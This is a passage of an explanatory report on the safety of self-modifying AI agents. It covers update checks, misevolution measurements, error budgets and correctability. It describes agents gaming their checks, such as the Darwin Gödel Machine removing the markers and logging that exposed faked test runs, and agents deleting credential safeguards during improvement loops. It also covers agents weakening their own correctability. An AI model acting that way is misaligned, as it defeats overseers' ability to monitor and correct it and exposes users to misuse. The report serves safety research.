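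The improvement depends on how much the judges' errors overlap. If three judges each approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes and all three had to agree, 0.6 per cent would pass if their errors were independent, but 18.5 per cent would pass if they always made the same mistakes. Models trained on similar data may well share mistakes, so He and Yu require judges from different model families and estimate the correlation between their errors from past decisions. Retraining any of the judges requires a new estimate. The reported safety figures exclude the scenarios that the researchers classified as ambiguous, where an exact rule is hardest to write and a panel would be most useful.

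## Agents that rewrite their own instructions and code, 2025 to 2026

An agent can change its own behaviour even when its model's weights stay fixed. For example, after fixing a bug, it may write a note about how it did so, and the surrounding program adds that note to the model's input when a similar bug appears.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, calls an agent self-evolving if its own experience updates stored material that shapes its later behaviour. Such agents can change their model weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps and helper agents they use for a task). Some also rewrite the instructions and code around the model, which developers call the harness. In each round of change, the agent attempts a task, receives feedback and proposes changes, and a selection rule decides which of them the system installs.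 An update check belongs just before installation.

Chen and colleagues stress that a stored change can be unsafe even if it came from a harmless event. Suppose a user tells an assistant to pay one invoice without asking for confirmation. If the assistant remembers this as "pay invoices without asking", the new rule may well save time, but it gives the assistant a permission that the user never granted.

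### Measured losses of safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harmful behaviour, even when nobody attacks the agent. They tested several existing self-improving systems before and after they had changed themselves:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, after three rounds of fixing software bugs | Refused requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
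| Workflow, after 20 rounds of optimisation on programming problems | Refused requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Weights, after practice on computer tasks chosen by the agent | Completed unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |

The last row gives figures from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) for SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen. SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before its self-training but did neither afterwards.

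The optimised workflow, which looked harmless, generated three solutions to each problem and selected one, usually the most detailed. This works well for ordinary programming, but when the request was for malware, the workflow selected a version that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. When Shao and colleagues tracked models that trained themselves for 200 steps, safety tended to fall throughout. A simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory behaved stably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with good ratings, and its behavior suddenly became unsafe. Measurements from the first 50 rounds would not have predicted the change.

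Gradual losses are also hard to detect, because each one is small. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a loss of 1 per cent per generation, too small for most tests to detect, compounds to about 40 per cent after 50 generations.

Some of Shao and colleagues' other figures show serious weaknesses but don't measure change, so an agent that never improves itself could have the same weaknesses. Across eight models, agents created and reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of 25 test cases, and in 76 per cent with the worst model. The best of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of 371 software projects with hidden malicious code.

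In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had evolved failed safety tests in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), while the same agents without evolution failed in 833 (24 per cent). Evolution also raised task completion from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent, so a selection rule that rewards only completed tasks would favour the less safe agents. The test cases came from a search for failures, so these rates do not estimate how often the agents would fail in ordinary use.

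When Shao and colleagues told the bug-fixing agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4 per cent.

### Tests in place of proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and relies on tests instead of proofs because, according to its abstract, proving that most changes are beneficial is impossible in practice.

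The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents. In each iteration, it selects parents from the archive, has them modify their own code, and tests the new agents on programming benchmarks. It adds some of them to the archive and discards the rest. Any archived agent can become a parent, so the search can return to a version that was not the best at the time. Sakana AI, one of the system's developers, reports on its page *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The Decoder reported that one run of 80 iterations took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

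A benchmark score supports a much narrower claim than the Gödel machine's theorem, because it measures only how well the new agent solves a sample of tasks, not the effects of its later rewrites. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that an agent's score poorly predicts how much further the agent can improve, so it ranks agents by the scores of their descendants instead.

Agents can also raise a score without doing what it is supposed to measure. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine tried to fix a known fault of coding agents, which sometimes claim to have run tests they never ran. It developed markers that exposed such claims, but in some cases it then removed the markers. The agent could not modify the program that selects parents and maintains the archive, but *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) points out that it removed the logging its detector relied on. An update check therefore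 needs its inputs protected as well as its code.

Tests that the agent writes for itself are even weaker. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes cases where these tests favoured a revised system that did worse than its predecessor on independent tests. It also reports that a poisoned benchmark can plant unsafe instructions in a coding agent, and that these instructions can still affect the agent's descendants after further evolution on clean tasks.

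### Keeping a rule only if old cases still work

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let an agent write rules for itself but give a separate program the decision about which rules last. The model's weights never change. The process has four stages:

1. **Detect.** The program scores the agent after every turn. It reacts if a score has stayed below 0.5 without improving for ten turns, or has dropped more than 0.15 below its peak. If closer inspection confirms a failure, the program saves the session as a case it can replay.
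2. **Notice.** It puts a report of the failure in a workspace outside the conversation.
3. **Heal.** The agent reads the report and writes a rule meant to prevent the failure.
4. **Validate.** The program replays up to three failed cases and two protected cases with the rule in force. Protected cases are saved sessions in which the agent did well on at least some measures.

The rule becomes permanent only if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed cases and does not lower any score in any replayed case by 0.05 or more. Suppose an agent misses an order because it read only the first page of a list, and then writes the rule "always read every page". Replay might show that the rule fixes this failure but makes the agent run out of time on a task with a very long list. The program would then reject the rule.

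The program compares each replay with the original session. This is stricter than comparing each version with the previous one, which would allow ten successive rules to lower a score by 0.04 each, or 0.4 in total.

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 pairs of runs, using four models and three families of benchmarks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the program kept 1,244. It rejected 383 rules because of their replay results, and 211 of these (55 per cent) had improved the failure that prompted them but damaged a protected case. Testing only the original failure would have let all 211 through. This is good evidence that an update check has to test old behaviour as well as new.

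The evidence that the harness improves the agent is weaker. Average task scores were higher in all 16 pairs, but the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. In the larger of those two comparisons, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The study had no group of agents that kept every rule they wrote, so the gain could come from the rules rather than the checking. The harness raised costs by 72 per cent and made runs between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

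The program also reached only about 800 of its 2,306 verdicts by replay. For the others, it used a forward trial, in which it leaves the rule in force for three more sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes rarer. A forward trial includes no protected cases. Four of the 16 runs used command-line tasks, which the program could not replay, and it rejected nothing in those runs.

Rules that pass testing separately can still lower scores when combined. With one model, the harness improved scores by 0.017 in the first quarter of a run and lowered them by 0.016 in the last quarter, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The program retests the whole set of rules on saved cases, but this decline was too small and too widely spread for that test to detect. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the model may have had too much text to attend to.

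Tayebati and colleagues state two limits that matter for safety. First, they assume that the agent is not adversarial and will not try to bypass the workspace or manipulate the evaluator. Second, the program cannot detect damage to behaviour that none of its cases test. Its scores measure task performance, so a rule that made the agent careless with passwords could pass every replay.

A new rule also takes effect provisionally during its trial, so it can cause harm before the program rejects it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that when an agent repairs itself, a correct final program does not show that every intermediate version was safe to run. An action check has to keep the invariant true during a trial.

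A stricter update check is not necessarily more accurate. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent but raised the rate of missed improvements from 0 to 16.5 per cent. The verdicts matched later performance on new tasks only about 56 per cent of the time.

### An error budget over updates

Even an accurate test will eventually make a mistake if an agent keeps proposing changes. Suppose 20 harmful updates each face an independent test with a 5 per cent chance of false acceptance. The probability that at least one passes is

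1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that keeps retrying a blocked action, but an accepted update stays in place and affects everything the agent does afterwards, including the updates it proposes next.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit on the probability of ever accepting a bad update and divide it among the tests. One of their schedules allows the test of update t a false-acceptance probability of

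0.05 × 6/(π²t²).

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so these probabilities never add up to more than 0.05, however long the agent runs. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5 per cent even if the errors are related. Each test must remain valid given everything that happened before it, for example by using data drawn after the candidate is final. Failed attempts also use up their share of the 0.05, and a restart must not reset the count.

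Later tests therefore need more evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of test cases, each of which compares the old and new versions. For a true improvement of 5 percentage points and a 90 per cent chance of accepting it, the formula gives:

| Update | Permitted chance of false acceptance | Sufficient test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9,200 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 15,200 |
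| 20 | 0.0076% | 16,900 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 20,700 |

The number of cases grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. The size of the improvement has a much larger effect. If update 20 improves the agent by 1 point instead of 5, the formula requires 25 times as many cases, or about 420,000. Other tests may need fewer, but small improvements always take many cases to confirm.

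If the number of observations per test is fixed, late updates seldom pass. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, with at most 512 observations, the chance of accepting a useful change was 28.7 per cent at a permitted error of 5 per cent, but only 4.6 per cent at the stricter error level that a similar schedule allows for the tenth test. They also prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from any one test can be, the agent will accept only finitely many updates and so eventually stop learning.

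Their experiments show little practical advantage over ordinary testing so far. In a numerical task, a system using a quick screening test accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5 per cent of runs. The error budget prevented this but needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5 per cent test for each update also prevented it, with slightly fewer evaluations than the budget. In another set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but nearly all the errors it avoided were changes with no effect. The final systems performed worse because they had missed useful changes.

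The guarantee concerns improvement on a chosen score. To use the budget for safety, designers would have to test whether the updated agent breaks a rule. Showing that it does so in fewer than one task in 1,000 takes about 3,500 independent trials without a violation at the first update and about 9,500 at the 20th. An agent that meets this standard could still break the rule several times in 10,000 tasks, so testing updates can reduce the number of violations an enforcer has to stop but cannot replace the enforcer.

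### Safeguards that disappear without a failed test

An accurate test can also approve a change that makes the agent less safe in future. A study by So and colleagues examined an assistant whose notes contain login details for several people. The assistant has four written safeguards. Each note names the owner of the login details, and the assistant is instructed to check the details against its own user's records, verify the account after logging in, and never act for anyone else. With the model used for most of the study, either the owner's name or the check against the records was a sufficient safeguard by itself.

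If the assistant deletes one of those two safeguards, the other still prevents misuse, so tests show no new harm. The deletion may even save time and improve the score. If a later edit removes the other, the assistant may have no reliable protection against misuse. This is what So and colleagues call masked erosion. They measure it by how many more safeguards the agent could lose before misuse exceeds 5 per cent.

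One study covered 411 improvement loops. In most of them, a program proposed deleting one safeguard per round. When the loop accepted any version that solved more tasks, five of six assistants ended up unprotected. Requiring the improvement to be statistically significant prevented this in all six runs, because the safeguards barely reduced the number of tasks solved and the apparent gains from deleting them were mostly noise.

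The significance test did not help when a safeguard actually lowered task success. In a second environment, an agent had to clean up files and locks on a simulated service, and one safeguard made it ask the owner first. Here, So and colleagues varied how often the owner failed to reply. When the safeguard lowered task success by 15 percentage points, all six agents kept it if the loop tested each change on 20 tasks, but all six lost it if the loop used 40, because the larger tests were better at detecting that the deletion improved the score. Testing on more tasks makes it less likely that a change is approved by luck, but it also makes harmful deletions easier to approve if the score leaves out something important.

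Testing directly for harm stopped the loops from removing the last working safeguard, but they still removed redundant ones. One assistant that had passed such tests misused credentials in 2.5 per cent of runs with its original model and in 57.5 per cent with a weaker model, which relied on different safeguards. Developers therefore have to retest the written safeguards when they change the model.

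So and colleagues tested two remedies. The first keeps the safety text where the agent cannot edit it. The second tests every new version several times, each time with a different safeguard removed, and accepts it only if the remaining safeguards still prevent harm. The second remedy kept every agent protected, but it lowered task success in the clean-up environment by 35 percentage points.

Keeping a rule's text unchanged does not always preserve the behaviour. GEPA, an existing optimiser, kept every credential rule word for word in all three of its runs, but in two of them it rewrote the template for notes to include an instruction for the assistant to log in with the stored details. The weaker model then misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one rewritten template and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 before. These numbers are small, and the study covers only two environments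 with one kind of harm each, so it explains a mechanism but does not show how common it is.

### Whether tighter is always safer

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a system that avoids some of these problems by letting the agent make its own policy stricter without permission but requiring a person to approve any change that loosens it. Soni built and tested the system alone and acknowledges that all the results are self-graded.

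Every action must pass through a control program that gives it a risk score. If the program allows the action, it issues a single-use token for that action, and the component that carries out actions rejects any action without one. Soni modelled this mechanism as a finite system with 291 reachable states and checked three properties in all of them: no action happens without a token, no action happens after a supervisor has stopped the agent, and no token works twice. To confirm that the checker could detect faults, Soni broke the model in three ways, and the checker found a violation each time.

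The proof covers a small model of the control logic, but not the component that calculates risk scores. If that component gives a dangerous action a low score, the control program issues a valid token and all three properties remain true. Soni also reports that the system blocked all 432 attacks in a test. Even if these were a random sample of independent attacks, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.7 per cent.

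The agent proposes policy changes in a restricted language that can express only policy rules, such as thresholds and blocked categories, so it cannot propose a change to the program that evaluates its proposals. That program independently determines whether each change tightens or loosens the policy, tests the change, and rejects it if its effects differ from the prediction. In one demonstration, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies a person from 0.80 to 0.59.

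For rules that only forbid actions, one-way tightening gives the same guarantee as Progent's check on rule changes. After any number of updates, the agent still cannot do anything the original policy forbade. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists as an open question which safety properties can survive long sequences of different updates. One property that can is that the agent never makes a tool call outside a given list, and preserving it uses none of the error budget.

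But tightening can be dangerous when safety depends on taking an action. Suppose a car's new policy forbids braking harder than 3 m/s², perhaps because hard braking alarmed passengers. The policy allows fewer commands than the old one, so it counts as tighter. At 20 m/s and 50 m from an obstacle, the car could previously stop in 40 m. Now it needs 66.7 m and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. Similarly, a ban on deleting files could stop an agent from removing a password it had published by mistake. An automatic tightening rule must therefore also require that every action the fallback may need is still allowed.

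A lower threshold may also lead people to read notifications less carefully, because they receive more of them. If risk scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 would raise the share of actions that trigger a notification from 20 to 41 per cent. The comparison also assumes that the scoring stays the same. If the scoring component learns to give lower scores, a threshold of 0.59 could let more actions through without a notification than 0.80 did before.

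Unnecessary restrictions also accumulate, because the agent can adopt one by itself but only a person can remove it. An attacker could exploit this by provoking near misses until the agent blocks most useful work. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* calls it an open question whether a self-improving loop can preserve a safety property without human input. Soni's design still needs people, at least to remove unnecessary restrictions.

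One-way tightening works only for policies that a program can compare. Nobody can prove, for example, that adding "be careful with credentials" to a model's instructions will restrict the model to a subset of what it did before.

### Losing the ability to be corrected

The checks described so far test what an agent does. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that an agent can keep behaving well while becoming harder to correct. They call an agent teachable if it can still learn from new human feedback and apply the lesson to new situations after any changes it is allowed to make to itself.

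The argument starts from agents that can change how they learn. Such an agent might alter which concepts it can represent, how strongly feedback affects it, or which future changes it accepts. If corrections tend to lower the reward it is optimising, changes that weaken their effect will tend to raise that reward, so the agent could adopt such changes without any hostile intent. Tests of its current behaviour would not reveal the problem, and by the time developers wanted to correct the agent, further training might no longer work.

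Few current agents fully satisfy the first premise. An agent that writes notes or rules doesn't change its model's weights, so developers can delete the text and train the model as before. Agents that train themselves do change their weights, but usually with a fixed, human-designed learning algorithm. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code, but not the process that selects which versions to keep.

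The premise about incentives is plausible but untested. Wang and colleagues note that neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn after long training, but this happens without any incentive. In work by So and colleagues, agents lost safeguards that lowered their scores. This is closer to the predicted pressure, but the agents edited written rules rather than the way they learn.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment provides little support. They trained one version of a small classifier for the planned time and another for longer, then gave both the same corrections. Accuracy on new correction data rose by 0.0050 in the first version and 0.0044 in the second. The difference of 0.0006 is much smaller than the reported spread of 0.003 to 0.004, and neither classifier modified itself. Wang and colleagues present the study as an illustration, not as validation.

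A result from Shao and colleagues suggests that self-training may make a model harder to correct. Brief safety training raised the share of safe responses from a model that had trained itself from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training. But the safety training was deliberately light. To show that self-training had made the model harder to correct, researchers would have to give the same safety training to an equally unsafe model that had not trained itself.

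Developers could test for this loss directly by training a copy of the agent on a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes on new examples. Wang and colleagues propose rejecting any update that pushes this effect below a minimum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designers require the corrections to reduce an unwanted behaviour by at least 20 percentage points. At release, the corrections cut it from 30 to 5 per cent of cases. If they cut it only from 30 to 18 per cent after an update, the check rejects the update, even if the agent's test scores are unchanged. The check requires a training run for every update, and the agent must not be able to alter it.

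Developers can also reverse the loss if they have kept an earlier version, although restoring it discards everything the agent has learned since. Restoring it may not be enough if the agent has already passed its changes on to other agents or shared files. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether repairs reach those agents and files, or whether repairs last once learning resumes.

Wang and colleagues consider the objection that hard constraints are safer than relying on an agent to remain teachable. They reply that constraints limit what the agent does now but do not ensure that anyone can retrain it when circumstances change. The objection is strong for an invariant that engineers can state exactly. The car's enforcer will brake in time even if the planner no longer responds to training, and engineers can change the enforcer's rules without retraining the planner. Teachability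 matters more for requirements that nobody can write as a rule, such as giving honest advice, because engineers can correct the agent on these only by teaching it.
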